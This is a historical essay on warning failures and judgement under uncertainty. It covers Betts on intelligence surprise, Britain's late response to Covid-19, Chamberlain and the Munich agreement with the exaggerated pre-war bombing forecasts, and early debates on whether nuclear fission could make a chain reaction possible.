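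Richard Betts, a political scientist, doubted that any reform could end such failures. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he wrote that the evidence is bound to be ambiguous, and that reforms introduced after one failure tend to decay before the next. He found that the usual proposals were impractical or created new problems. An official devil's advocate soon becomes easy to ignore because everyone knows his job is to disagree with the prevailing view. Giving rival analysts equal access to the president strengthens bad arguments along with good ones, and the president usually isn't expert enough to tell them apart.

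Assuming the worst, or simply sounding the alarm sooner, leads to more false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an enemy attacks once in ten years. A warning system detects 80% of attacks but also raises a false alarm in 5% of the other months. Over the ten years, the government gets about six false alarms, and each warning has a 12% chance of being right. Engineers then make the system more sensitive. It now detects 95% of attacks but raises a false alarm in 15% of the other months, so the government gets about 18 false alarms and a warning is right only 5% of the time. If ministers acted on every warning before but now ignore more than one in six, the country is worse protected than it was under the old system.

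Betts gives the example of Israel in 1973. In May, its commanders thought an attack was more likely than they did in October. David Elazar, the chief of staff, took the danger in May seriously, and nothing happened. He afterwards complained that he could no longer argue effectively with the intelligence officers. In October he was right, but he failed to persuade his colleagues before Egypt and Syria attacked on the 6th.

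Israeli reformers then proposed several changes, including a special intelligence adviser to the prime minister and a stronger research department in the foreign ministry. Betts points out that the United States already had equivalents of all of them, yet American intelligence had missed the same attack.

Betts also repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who resembles the guard at the pillow shop. The researcher served from 1903 to 1950 and heard predictions of war every year. "I denied it each time," he supposedly said. "I was only wrong twice," referring to the two world wars.

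Grabo notes in *Warning Intelligence* that even other officials may not notice a successful warning. An analyst who prevents a war may therefore get little credit for it, just as a president may get little credit for building a levee.

Betts blames major failures less on institutions than on the psychology of leaders, who often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. He calls failures "inevitable" in the sense that some will happen, but their number can still fall. An agency that cuts its misses from four in ten to two in ten has improved, even if those two are still disasters. His argument supports expecting less from reforms more than it supports not trying them.

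The public's willingness to pay for vigilance may also fade. After a man tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit in December 2009, *Terrorism Risks and 'Timeless Problems'*, an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that following up every scrap of information about possible terrorists would require many more staff and waste much of their effort, and that people would eventually grow tired of the expense, until there was another disaster.

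### Britain before the first lockdown

For years before Covid-19, the British government had considered a pandemic one of the most serious risks facing the country. But according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024), the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and was designed for influenza. The strategy assumed that nobody could stop such a virus from spreading, so it focused on treating the sick and coping with the dead. Officials had given little thought to mass testing, contact tracing or closing much of the economy.

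In 2016, British health officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, which, like Covid-19, is caused by a coronavirus, and the exercise raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing. A larger exercise on influenza the same year produced a long list of recommendations. Most were still unfinished when Covid-19 arrived, partly because staff had been moved to prepare for a possible exit from the European Union without a deal. Documents and witnesses confirm this example of the competition for attention that Jones and Baumgartner describe.

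A false alarm may also have influenced the planners. In July 2009, the government published a worst-case scenario of 65,000 deaths from swine flu. The disease killed 457 people in Britain, and the response cost more than £1 billion. An official review found the spending proportionate, but a minister who remembered 2009 had some reason to doubt the next worst-case scenario.

In early 2020, the worst-case scenario was that up to 80% of the UK population would catch the new virus. If it killed 1% of them, more than 500,000 people would die. Baroness Hallett, who chairs the UK's Covid inquiry, says in her statement on the *Module 2 Report* that all four UK governments knew of this scenario. She calls February "a lost month". Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reports that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, chaired no meetings of Cobra, the government's emergency committee, that month,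 and that activity slowed during the school holiday. He first chaired a Cobra meeting on the virus on 2 March.

Ministers had heard the worst case, but they had also heard that the country was ready, which was a common view at the time. Only months before, an international index had ranked Britain second in the world for health security. The inquiry's summary, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), refers to misleading assurances from the Department of Health and Social Care. A minister could therefore take the threat seriously and still see no need to act herself, because she thought another department had it under control. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland relied too much on the UK government to lead.

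On 16 March, the government asked people to avoid unnecessary contact and asked households with symptoms to isolate. It closed schools and pubs at the end of that week, and on 23 March it ordered everyone to stay at home. The inquiry found that a lockdown on or just after 16 March would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July.

### How good the estimate is

The figure comes from a model and matches the result of *Key Epidemiological Drivers and Impact of Interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 Epidemic in England* (2021), in which Edward Knock and colleagues estimated that locking down a week earlier would have cut deaths in the first wave from 48,600 to 25,600. The range for the lower figure was 15,900 to 38,400, so an earlier lockdown could have prevented as few as about 10,000 deaths or as many as about 33,000. If infections double in a week, a lockdown that starts a week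 earlier starts with half as many. The result is therefore not implausible, though people who underestimate exponential growth will find it surprisingly large.

The model assumes that people would have obeyed an order on 16 March as well as they obeyed the one on 23 March, after another week of frightening news. In 2021 the statistician Simon Wood raised a more fundamental objection. He worked backwards from the dates of deaths and concluded that fatal infections had probably begun to fall before the lockdown. If he is right, the voluntary measures were already working, and a compulsory order a week earlier would have added less than the model implies. Officials had some reason at the time to doubt that the voluntary measures were working. A message sent the day before the lockdown, reproduced in the BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story*, said that Londoners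 were ignoring the advice and that shopping areas were busy.

Wood's argument is more an objection to the lockdown than a defence of the delay. If advice was enough to reverse the epidemic's growth, giving it a week or two earlier would have saved many lives with much less disruption than a lockdown. The inquiry suggests that earlier restrictions might have made a lockdown shorter or unnecessary, although that is harder to quantify.

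The estimate also stops on 1 July. Some of the people spared in the spring would have caught the virus and died in the second wave, before they could be vaccinated. The estimate counts only deaths from Covid-19, not any harm done by preventing them. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 3 October 2023* (2023) describes harms that accompanied the lockdowns, including damage to mental health and education, untreated illness and a 10% fall in GDP in 2020. The virus would have caused some of this anyway, and a lockdown that began earlier might have ended earlier. But an estimate that leaves out these harms won't persuade someone who thinks lockdowns did more harm than good.

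The decision on 16 March was harder than it looks in hindsight. With so few tests, nobody knew how many people were infected. On 10 March, the government's scientific advisers thought Britain was four or five weeks behind Italy, but it was probably closer to two. They had not been pressing ministers for a national lockdown. A minister who waited a week in those conditions before confining 67 million people to their homes may have been wrong without being complacent.

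Given what people could know at the time, the failure to prepare in February is harder to excuse than the failure to lock down a week sooner. The government could have expanded testing, bought protective equipment and worked out how a lockdown would operate without knowing whether the worst case would come true, and these steps would have cost little compared with the possible loss.

The inquiry had minutes, private messages and 166 witnesses for this part of its investigation, so it could learn far more about motives than anyone can from election results. But it studied one pandemic in one country, whose four governments were not independent of each other, so it can't establish which of the causes it found would make other governments late. Britain had only rehearsed a MERS outbreak, while South Korea had one in 2015 that killed 38 people and introduced emergency rules afterwards. Using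 those rules, South Korea approved its first Covid-19 test on 4 February 2020 and was soon testing thousands of people a day.

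## The Munich agreement of 1938

In the early hours of 30 September 1938, the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Italy agreed in Munich that Germany could take the Sudetenland, the border region of Czechoslovakia where most of its three million German speakers lived. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, flew home and told a cheering crowd that he believed it was "peace for our time", but Britain and Germany were at war eleven months later.

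Munich is an odd choice as the standard example of complacency, because Chamberlain's government had been rearming for years, read alarming reports about Germany and was terrified of German bombers. The Cabinet's minutes and many of Chamberlain's private letters survive, so historians can follow what ministers believed about Hitler's aims, bombing and the military balance. Ministers made serious mistakes about all three, and were far too pessimistic about bombing.

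### From the Ten Year Rule to the guarantee to Poland

In August 1919, the British government told its armed forces to plan on the assumption that there would be no great war for ten years. In 1928, Winston Churchill, then the finance minister, persuaded it to restart the ten-year period every day. Ministers dropped this Ten Year Rule in March 1932, after Japan had invaded Manchuria and ten months before Hitler became chancellor of Germany.

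The Ten Year Rule assumed that Britain would not fight a major war for the next ten years. Britain next went to war with a great power in September 1939, so the assumption was correct every day until September 1929 and wrong only for its last two and a half years. But it stayed the same whatever was happening abroad. The columnist Gwynne Dyer, in The Korea Times' *Stop the Munich analogies* (2024), treats the rule's end in 1932 as proof that Britain wasn't complacent. Ministers had certainly changed their minds by then, but they agreed to drop the rule only on the understanding that this did not by itself justify more spending, and defence spending hardly rose for the next two years.

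In 1935, Hitler announced that Germany had an air force and was bringing back conscription, in breach of the Treaty of Versailles. In March 1936, he sent troops into the Rhineland, the part of Germany bordering France and Belgium, where German troops were banned by treaty. Only three battalions crossed to the west bank of the Rhine (Record 2005, *Appeasement Reconsidered*), but Britain and France did nothing. On 12 March 1938, the German army entered Austria, and Hitler annexed the country.

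Czechoslovakia was Germany's obvious next target. It was allied with France, so a German attack might draw France and then Britain into a war. That summer the British sent Lord Runciman to mediate between the Czech government and the Sudeten Germans. Chamberlain told the House of Commons on 28 September that Runciman had decided by mid-August that the two sides' proposals were too far apart to negotiate on (Hansard, 1938).

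Chamberlain then flew to Germany three times in two weeks. On 15 September, at Berchtesgaden, Hitler demanded the Sudetenland. Chamberlain pressed the French and the Czechs into accepting this demand and went to Godesberg on 22 September to tell Hitler. Hitler replied that this was no longer enough and that he wanted his troops to occupy the region within days, before anyone had settled the new border. The Czechs mobilised their army, Britain mobilised its fleet, and Londoners dug trenches in the parks. In a radio broadcast reproduced by Beers and Politics, Chamberlain called it horrible that the British were trying on gas masks over "a quarrel in a far-away country" whose people they knew nothing about.

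On 28 September, Hitler accepted a last-minute proposal for a conference. The Czechs took no part in the negotiations at Munich, which gave him the Sudetenland in stages between 1 and 10 October. These terms were only slightly better for the Czechs than what he had demanded at Godesberg.

On 15 March 1939, German troops occupied Prague. On 31 March, Chamberlain promised to defend Poland's independence. Hitler invaded Poland on 1 September, and Britain declared war two days later.

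### What Hitler wanted

British officials suspected early on that Hitler might be planning a war of conquest. In April 1933, the ambassador in Berlin sent London a long warning based on *Mein Kampf*, and the next year a committee of senior officials named Germany the "ultimate potential enemy". The rival view was that Hitler would stop once he had brought German speakers into one state and undone the Treaty of Versailles, which many people in Britain thought unfair.

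For several years, events did little to show whether Hitler's aims were limited. He would have moved into the Rhineland, annexed Austria and claimed the Sudetenland whether he wanted only to unite the Germans or to dominate Europe. To use invented numbers, if a minister in 1935 saw a 30% chance that Hitler's aims were unlimited, and each of these three events was 1.2 times as likely if they were, the minister's estimate should have risen only to 43%. People who list the three events as ignored warnings overlook how little each one helped to distinguish between the two aims.

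The occupation of Prague was much better evidence, because its people were mostly Czechs. If the occupation was 20 times as likely under unlimited aims as under limited ones, it raises the probability of unlimited aims from 43% to 94%. Chamberlain changed his mind at about that time. Two days after the occupation, he asked in a speech whether it was a step towards dominating the world by force, and he told his sister that it was now impossible to deal with Hitler. He may then have overreacted by guaranteeing Poland, which Britain had no means of defending. He gave the guarantee in a hurry, partly because of a false report that a German attack was about to begin.

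But Hitler had already given fairly good evidence that his aims were unlimited at Godesberg, where Chamberlain offered him what he had asked for a week earlier and he turned it down. Someone who cared only about the Sudeten Germans had less reason to refuse than someone who wanted to destroy Czechoslovakia. The refusal was not conclusive, since Hitler might have feared that the Czechs would stall. Even so, if it was three times as likely under unlimited aims as under limited ones, the minister's estimate should have risen from 43% to 69% almost six months before Germany occupied Prague.

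Ministers also had warnings that Hitler was ready to fight. Hansard (1938) records the speech that Duff Cooper, who resigned from the Cabinet over Munich, gave to the Commons on 3 October. He said that when ministers came back from holiday at the end of August, they found a mass of information from diplomats, secret sources and travelling members of parliament. Europe was full of rumours, but all the information indicated that Germany was preparing for war at the end of September. Cooper was justifying his resignation, so he had a reason to make the evidence sound unanimous. Nevile Henderson, the ambassador in Berlin, was less sure. In a letter of 6 September, he put the chances that Hitler would in effect announce peace rather than war at the coming Nuremberg rally at "about 50-50" (Henderson, 1938). He guessed peace, and wanted British newspapers to write Hitler up as an apostle of peace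 if he was right.

### Chamberlain and Halifax

Chamberlain's opinion of Hitler moved back and forth in 1938. The day after German troops entered Austria, he wrote to one of his sisters that force was evidently the only argument Germany understood. In another letter, shortly before he met Hitler at Berchtesgaden, he called him a "lunatic" (Trubowitz and Harris 2014, *When states appease*). After about three hours with Hitler, he wrote that he had seen hardness and ruthlessness in his face, but thought him "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word".

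Like the people in Griffin and Tversky's experiments, Chamberlain gave too much weight to striking evidence. A long private talk with a dictator makes a strong impression, but it is poor evidence that the dictator will keep his promises, especially if he gains by seeming sincere. Hitler's record was better evidence. In July 1936 he had signed an agreement recognising Austria's independence, and he broke it 20 months later.

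Hitler's refusal at Godesberg did not shake Chamberlain's trust in him. According to the Cabinet minutes for 24 September, Chamberlain said the crucial question was whether Hitler was telling the truth when he said he wanted racial unity and not the domination of Europe. That was the right question, but Chamberlain answered it from his impression of the man. He believed Hitler because he thought Hitler would not deliberately deceive someone he respected.

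Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, agreed with Chamberlain that day. That evening Sir Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the Foreign Office, told Halifax bluntly that he was wrong. Cadogan wrote in his diary that Hitler had hypnotised Chamberlain and that Chamberlain had hypnotised Halifax. Halifax slept badly, and the next morning he told the Cabinet that his views had changed. He said that Hitler had given nothing and was dictating terms as though he had won a war. Halifax would not press the Czechs to accept, and he doubted that peace could be secure while the Nazi regime lasted. Chamberlain passed him a note calling his change of view a horrible blow.

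Halifax had the same reports as Chamberlain and learned nothing new about Hitler overnight, but he reached the opposite conclusion after Cadogan, whom he trusted, made him think about them again. It probably also helped that Halifax hadn't been at Godesberg and had no personal understanding with Hitler to protect. Two men are too few to show which of these things mattered most. Still, Cadogan had an advantage over official devil's advocates, who Betts found were easy to ignore, because nobody had given him the job of disagreeing.

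Halifax's policy changed less than his beliefs. He stiffened the British position for a few days, and then supported the Munich agreement.

### The bomber

At the same Cabinet meeting on 24 September, Chamberlain described his flight home from Godesberg. As he came up the Thames over London, he had imagined a German bomber following the same course and asked himself what protection he could give to the thousands of homes below.

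Richard Titmuss traced the forecasts behind this fear in *The Expected Consequences*, a chapter of his official history *Problems of Social Policy* (1950). In 1924, the Air Staff calculated from the few German raids of 1917 and 1918 that each ton of bombs would kill or injure fifty people. Whenever the Air Staff raised its estimate of the tonnage Germany could drop, officials multiplied the new figure by fifty. By 1937, most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the fifty came from. In March 1938, 42 tons of bombs dropped on Barcelona reportedly caused 3,000 casualties, and the government's air-raid department raised its multiplier to 72.

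In 1937, planners assumed an attack would last sixty days, kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. That is 30,000 casualties a day, from 600 tons of bombs at fifty casualties a ton. The Ministry of Health later calculated that it might need between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds. The Home Office considered mass graves, because coffins would have required 20 million square feet of timber a month. Eminent psychiatrists suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, and London's police commissioner asked for 17,000 soldiers to control crowds and prevent panic.

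Titmuss compared the forecasts with the results in a later chapter, *Arithmetic of Stress*, and gave the final count of deaths in an appendix, *Civilian Casualties in Gt. Britain caused by enemy action during 1939–45*.

| | Forecast before the war | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed | 600,000 in sixty days | 60,595 in the whole war |
| Killed and injured per ton of bombs | 50 to 72 | 15 to 20 in large cities |
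| Bombs on London | Nearly 10,000 tons in the first two weeks | Less than that from piloted aircraft in the whole war |

The 60,595 deaths include people killed by flying bombs, rockets and shells fired across the Channel. Air raids killed about 41,900 people between the start of 1940 and the end of June 1941, by which time the heaviest raids were over, according to government figures in Hansard (1941). The expected wave of mental breakdowns did not occur.

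The comparison is a little unfair to the planners. Shelters and evacuation saved some lives, and Germany did not begin its mass attacks until a year into the war. A government planning hospitals also has to consider the worst case. Later in the war, British and American bombers killed several hundred thousand German civilians, although that took years and more than a million tons of bombs. But Titmuss thought the gap between the predicted and actual casualty rates was far too wide for technical explanations. He blamed uncritical use of past evidence, a lack of research into what bombs do, and exaggerated ideas about air attack and German strength.

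The forecasts also left out the difficulty of reaching Britain. *The Appeasement Puzzle and Competition Neglect* (Pischedda, 2022) explains that German doctrine in 1938 reserved bombers mainly for supporting the army, which would have been busy fighting the Czechs and the French. German fighters could not fly from Germany to London and back, so the bombers would have had to come unescorted unless Germany first conquered Belgium or France. This would have reassured few British planners, because most believed that bombers could get through without fighters.

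They did update their belief about bombing in response to evidence, but only from a few nights in London in 1917–18 and a few days in Barcelona. Nobody reduced the estimate to allow for such small samples. A planner who treated either case as typical would overreact to weak evidence, as people did in the card experiments.

Preparing for mass death left officials unprepared for the damage that bombs actually did, as preparing for influenza later left Britain unprepared for Covid-19. When war broke out, hospitals emptied their beds for air-raid victims and sent some patients home untreated. In large cities, each ton of high explosive made about 80 people homeless temporarily and another 35 permanently, and by June 1941 about 2.25 million people had lost the use of their homes. A review of Titmuss's book in The Spectator (1950) said the homelessness took the authorities almost completely by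 surprise.

The forecasts of bombing deaths made it look sensible to gamble on Hitler's honesty. Suppose a minister thinks that giving up the Sudetenland has a one-in-three chance (an invented figure) of preventing war for good and otherwise only postpones it. If bombing would kill 600,000 people, giving way saves 200,000 lives on average. If it would kill 60,000, giving way saves only 20,000, a smaller gain to weigh against the greater strength Germany would bring to a later war. At Munich, Britain's exaggerated fear of a new weapon made it more tempting to trust Hitler, and so to underreact to a new kind of adversary.

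### The military balance

A concession could also make sense if it gave Britain time to grow stronger. Ministers knew that Britain was militarily weak in 1938. From the autumn of 1936, British intelligence reported that the German army and air force were expanding too fast for Britain and its allies to match. A report of February 1937 expected the German army to add 15 divisions a year. Britain planned to send two poorly equipped divisions to a war on the continent, and the French army was hardly growing at all.

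On 22 March 1938, ten days after German troops entered Austria, the Cabinet discussed whether to promise to defend Czechoslovakia. The chiefs of staff had advised that nobody could save it from being overrun and that German bombs would devastate British cities in the meantime. One minister, whom the minutes do not name, accepted that Britain was badly short of aircraft and guns but asked, "Would the relative position be any better tomorrow?" He thought that within two years Germany might have enough resources from conquered countries to win a long war. Other ministers replied that in two years the air force would have modern aircraft and the anti-aircraft batteries modern guns. That was true, but it didn't address how much stronger Germany might be by then.

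Pischedda calls this mistake competition neglect, the tendency to think about one's own strengths and forget that rivals are changing too. He gives the example of a film studio that releases a big film on a holiday weekend because the film is good, without considering that four other studios are doing the same. In his account, British ministers expected an immediate war to be terrible and saw that they could fix some of their own weaknesses in time, so they concluded that it was better to wait.

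British ministers already had the right figures but did not use them to compare Britain's prospects with Germany's. Pischedda found no evidence that they seriously disputed the intelligence reports or believed Britain was growing faster than Germany. The minister in charge of coordinating defence did not ask the chiefs of staff until 16 September 1938 how letting Germany absorb Czechoslovakia would affect the balance of power. The chiefs had not finished their study when Chamberlain signed the Munich agreement.

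In the year after the agreement, Germany gained more than Britain by most measures. Between October 1938 and September 1939, the German air force grew by 179% and the British by 91%. The number of German armoured divisions rose from three to six. On Germany's western border, the French advantage in divisions fell from 5:1 to 2.5:1. Germany also acquired the Czechs' weapons and arms factories without a fight, and no longer had to attack their mountain fortifications.

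Counts of aircraft and divisions miss some of what Britain gained from the delay. In the year after Munich, Britain largely replaced its obsolete fighters with Hurricanes and Spitfires and extended its chain of radar stations, both of which helped to save it in 1940. Pischedda replies that German fighters improved too, and that British ministers and air officers hardly mentioned the new technology when they debated the size of the air force. The delay may therefore have helped Britain's air defences in a way ministers had not expected. Britain was also more united by 1939, and Canada and South Africa, which might have stayed out of a war over the Sudetenland, joined the one over Poland.

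*Note of Meeting of U.K. and Dominions Representatives* records another reason Halifax gave for caution. He said France could either dishonour its treaty with the Czechs or fight a war of doubtful outcome, which would not stop the Germans from overrunning Czechoslovakia. He was probably right about Czechoslovakia, but the best argument for fighting in 1938 was that Germany would find it harder to win the whole war then than later, even if the Czechs lost their country at the start. The historian Williamson Murray, on whom Pischedda relies for many of his figures, thought that a war in 1938 would inevitably have ended in the collapse of the Nazi regime, with smaller losses. "Inevitably" is too strong for a war that never happened, particularly as hardly anyone foresaw France's defeat in 1940.

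### What the documents should contain

Historians disagree about why Chamberlain gave way, and their explanations predict different things about his papers.

Churchill's *The Gathering Storm* (1948) popularized the view that Chamberlain misjudged Hitler. R. A. C. Parker's *Chamberlain and Appeasement* (1993) gives a more careful version, arguing that Chamberlain had real alternatives and rejected them because he was convinced of his own policy. If they are right, we would expect Chamberlain to have told his sisters and colleagues in private that concessions could bring lasting peace.

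Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, argue instead that British leaders understood the Nazi threat and did not expect to avoid war. In their account, the leaders made concessions to delay war until rearmament had corrected the military balance, which they expected by the end of the decade. If they are right, British government papers should contain estimates of when Britain would be ready and comparisons with Germany's military growth, and ministers should have hurried to rearm further after Munich. Andrew Barros, Talbot Imlay and Evan Resnick replied in the same journal, in an exchange published as *Correspondence* (Barros, Imlay and colleagues, 2009).

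Christopher Layne agrees that Chamberlain was playing for time, but thinks he wanted Britain to become strong enough to avoid a war, not to fight one. George Peden's work on the Treasury supports this. He found that Britain rearmed to deter Germany from attacking, rather than for a war at any specific date. On this view, the papers should show ministers building up air defences at a pace the economy could sustain for years.

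Trubowitz and Harris argue that leaders appease when they need more security but have strong political reasons to spend money at home. If so, government papers from the period should show concern about taxes, exports and voters, and they largely do. In March 1936, the Cabinet agreed that rearmament must not restrict social services. Officials feared that paying for rearmament through taxes would bring back the depression, and that arms contracts would distract manufacturers from selling abroad.

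The idea that Chamberlain expected war fits his papers worst. He told the Cabinet on 24 September that he believed Hitler. On 31 October, a month after Munich, he complained to the Cabinet about a false emphasis on rearmament, as though the agreement had made it necessary to add to the existing programmes. He is unlikely to have said this if he had signed the agreement to gain a year to prepare for war. The Cabinet discussions that Pischedda examined also largely lack the comparisons with Germany's growth that Ripsman and Levy's account requires.

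There is better evidence for Ripsman and Levy's claim that Chamberlain wanted time. Defence spending had risen by about 40% in the year before the annexation of Austria, and he gave the same reasons for rearming in his private letters as in public, so he wasn't inventing them to please his critics. But he could have trusted Hitler and still wanted time to rearm as a precaution.

Layne and Peden therefore best explain the rearmament programme, while Parker best explains September 1938. Domestic pressure explains well why Britain rearmed so slowly before 1938, but it can't explain why Chamberlain came back from Berchtesgaden with a better opinion of Hitler. In a later article on Sir Horace Wilson, Chamberlain's closest adviser, Peden himself found that the evidence broadly supports Parker's reading of Munich.

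Record thinks it became clear only in hindsight that appeasement was wrong. He lists what constrained British and French leaders, including memories of the First World War, guilt about Versailles and American isolationism, and points out that France had 16 governments between 1932 and 1940. He also argues that Hitler could be neither appeased nor deterred. If so, the deterrent Layne describes would have failed even if Britain had built it perfectly.

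Some people objected before the outcome was known. On 20 September, the Auckland Star's *Cabinet Approves* (1938) reported that the *New York Times* had called the first reported terms a complete surrender and said there were other choices. A newspaper would not be held responsible for the bombing if its advice proved wrong, so this shows only that doubt was possible. Given what ministers knew, the decision to give up the Sudetenland was defensible. It is harder to excuse Chamberlain for trusting Hitler after Godesberg, or the Cabinet for waiting until mid-September to ask for a study it could have ordered in March.

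### Munich as an analogy

After the war, American presidents took from Munich the lesson that giving in to an aggressive dictator only leads to a bigger war later, and Record shows that they applied it often. Harry Truman compared the communists in Korea with Hitler in 1950. Lyndon Johnson said that if he left Vietnam he would be "doing exactly what Chamberlain did", and predicted that other countries would fall like dominoes. When the communists won in 1975, Laos and Cambodia fell too, but Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia did not. Record notes that North Vietnam's ambitions had never extended beyond the former French Indochina.

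In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied the 1965 decisions that took the United States into Vietnam. He argued that leaders use analogies to work out what kind of situation they are in, what is at stake and what is likely to succeed, as well as to win support for decisions they have already made. If he is right, the Munich analogy had already distorted leaders' judgment about Vietnam before they used it in speeches.

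American leaders continued to apply the lesson of Munich after the Vietnam War. George H. W. Bush applied it to Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, and Bill Clinton to Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević, before the war over Kosovo. In August 2002, when an interviewer asked about evidence of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, recalled the countries that had said they did not have enough evidence about Hitler. After the invasion the following year, the Americans found no stockpiles of these weapons. Rumsfeld had treated a lack of evidence as a reason for alarm, and that reasoning could have justified attacking almost any country.

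Record does not think all these wars were mistakes. He considers Iraq's seizure of Kuwait unacceptable, for instance. He objects to the assumption that aggressors are normally insatiable, since most want something limited and few have had Hitler's combination of ambition, military power and willingness to gamble. In the terms used earlier, a leader who relies on Munich is using a reference class with one member, chosen because it turned out so badly. A belief formed that way is hard to correct, because a president who fights can say that firmness worked if the enemy goes no further, or that he should have started sooner if he loses.

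The comparison is still persuasive. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* (2025) mentions a study in which historical analogies moved public support for a foreign policy by about 7 percent. The article was written when President Donald Trump was proposing that Ukraine give up territory for peace with Russia, and critics were calling this another Munich. It argues that the critics may be right, but that anyone who draws the comparison is claiming that the differences, such as Nazi Germany's lack of nuclear weapons, do not matter.

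Dyer goes to the other extreme and calls Munich irrelevant in a nuclear age. He notes that people who predict another great war have been wrong for 79 years, but that record does not rule out a real risk of one every year.

The Strategist suggests that policymakers who have an analogy in mind should ask what new evidence would make it implausible. For Munich, they could watch for a rival who raises his demands as soon as he is offered what he asked for, as Halifax noticed after Godesberg that Hitler had done. A rival who accepts the offer and stops is probably not another Hitler, though Hitler himself would have passed that test for more than five months after Munich.

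## The atomic bomb, the fall of France and alarms that proved false

Less than three months after the Munich agreement, two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus by a neutron. British planners had overestimated the danger from bombers by extrapolating from a few raids, but nobody had yet built a fission bomb, so anyone judging its danger had to rely on physics.

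### Moonshine

By 1933, people had been predicting atomic energy and atomic explosions for more than 30 years. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) collected many of the predictions in *Nuclear Fission*. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy called the earth a storehouse of explosives that might need only a detonator. Newspapers claimed that an ounce of radium could drive a car around the world. None of this had happened by 11 September 1933, when Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, said in a speech in England that anyone who expected to use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal" and with present knowledge was talking moonshine.

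Rutherford had good evidence. The year before, two of his colleagues had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released a lot of energy, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the machine used far more energy than it produced. He had also limited his claim to the means and knowledge available at the time. The Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) left out this limit and reported that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine, so its readers would have come away more certain than Rutherford was.

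He had once given a friend a weaker argument, that if atoms could be made to disintegrate in this way, it would have happened long ago on such an old planet. Otto Frisch, one of the physicists who explained fission in 1939, at first dismissed the possibility of a chain reaction for a similar reason, because uranium deposits had not exploded. In fact, a natural chain reaction had run in what is now Gabon about two billion years ago, as French scientists discovered in 1972. But nature never makes lumps of nearly pure bomb material, so the planet's long survival was no evidence of what would happen if people made one.

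That autumn, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from Berlin to London, thought of a way around Rutherford's objection. (The exact date is uncertain because he told the story in two versions, according to the BBC's *The man who dreamed of the atom bomb*.) Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the number of reactions would double at each step, and 80 doublings would use up about half a kilogram of uranium.

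But Szilard didn't know of any such element. The patent he applied for in 1934 relied partly on particles that nobody had observed, so an official could reasonably have ignored it. Szilard himself eventually gave up after his last promising element failed. On 21 December 1938, he asked the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent, a day before Hahn and Strassmann's paper reached its publisher.

### Fermi's ten per cent

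The news of fission changed some minds within hours. Robert Oppenheimer, at Berkeley, first "proved" that fission was impossible. After a colleague showed him the pulses of energy on a screen, he suggested within minutes that fission should release neutrons, and he was soon talking about bombs.

Szilard, now in New York, also expected neutrons and wanted physicists to keep the subject secret from Germany. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, he says he asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to pass this on to Enrico Fermi, who had just joined Columbia University. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When the two men asked him why, he said there was only a remote possibility of a chain reaction, by which he meant ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

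Fermi's estimate of 10% was defensible, because most exciting ideas in physics fail at some step and a chain reaction required two uncertain ones. Fission had to release neutrons, which nobody had yet seen it do, and enough of those neutrons had to cause further fissions before escaping or being absorbed. To use invented figures, a 25% chance for the first step and 40% for the second would give 10%.

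Szilard and Fermi disagreed mainly about how to respond to a ten per cent chance of a chain reaction. Szilard recalled that both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while he thought it meant assuming the reaction would happen and taking precautions.

Szilard and Fermi agreed on the cheapest precaution, which was to look for the neutrons. Szilard borrowed $2,000, rented a gram of radium and set up an experiment with Walter Zinn. On 3 March they saw the neutrons in a single afternoon. Fermi's own experiment, already under way, gave the same result. With the invented figures above, this result would have raised the chance of a chain reaction from 10% to 40%.

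Secrecy would have been a greater sacrifice, because it went against the open exchange on which physics depended, and it could only work if everyone took part. After the neutron results, Fermi agreed to delay publication. Then Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris published its results on 18 March, and Fermi saw no point in waiting. Szilard still wanted to wait, but after a few weeks George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department, decided that they should publish. In late April, two physicists in Hamburg wrote to the German war ministry about nuclear explosives. Szilard was right about the danger, and silence might have delayed such letters, but Columbia could not stop the Paris team from publishing, as Fermi had recognized.

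Szilard told the story of the exchange with Rabi years later, after he had been proved right. As far as the published record shows, nobody wrote down the ten per cent figure at the time.

### The question about pure uranium-235

For the rest of 1939, much of the new evidence made a bomb look less likely. Fermi and Szilard thought that uranium mixed with water would sustain a chain reaction, until a visiting physicist showed them that the water would absorb too many neutrons. Niels Bohr argued that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. In April he told colleagues that it would take "the entire efforts of a country" to separate enough for a bomb. His forecast of the effort was reasonable, but he wrongly assumed that no country would make it. The Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people.

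Governments reacted slowly to the first warnings. Fermi described the research to the US Navy in March 1939. Szilard recalled that nothing came of it, but Badash and colleagues found that the Navy offered $1,500 for research to the Carnegie Institution, which did the work but declined the money. Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt on 2 August, which Roosevelt received in October. Smyth records in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* that the president's new uranium committee, chaired by Lyman Briggs, first met on 21 October.

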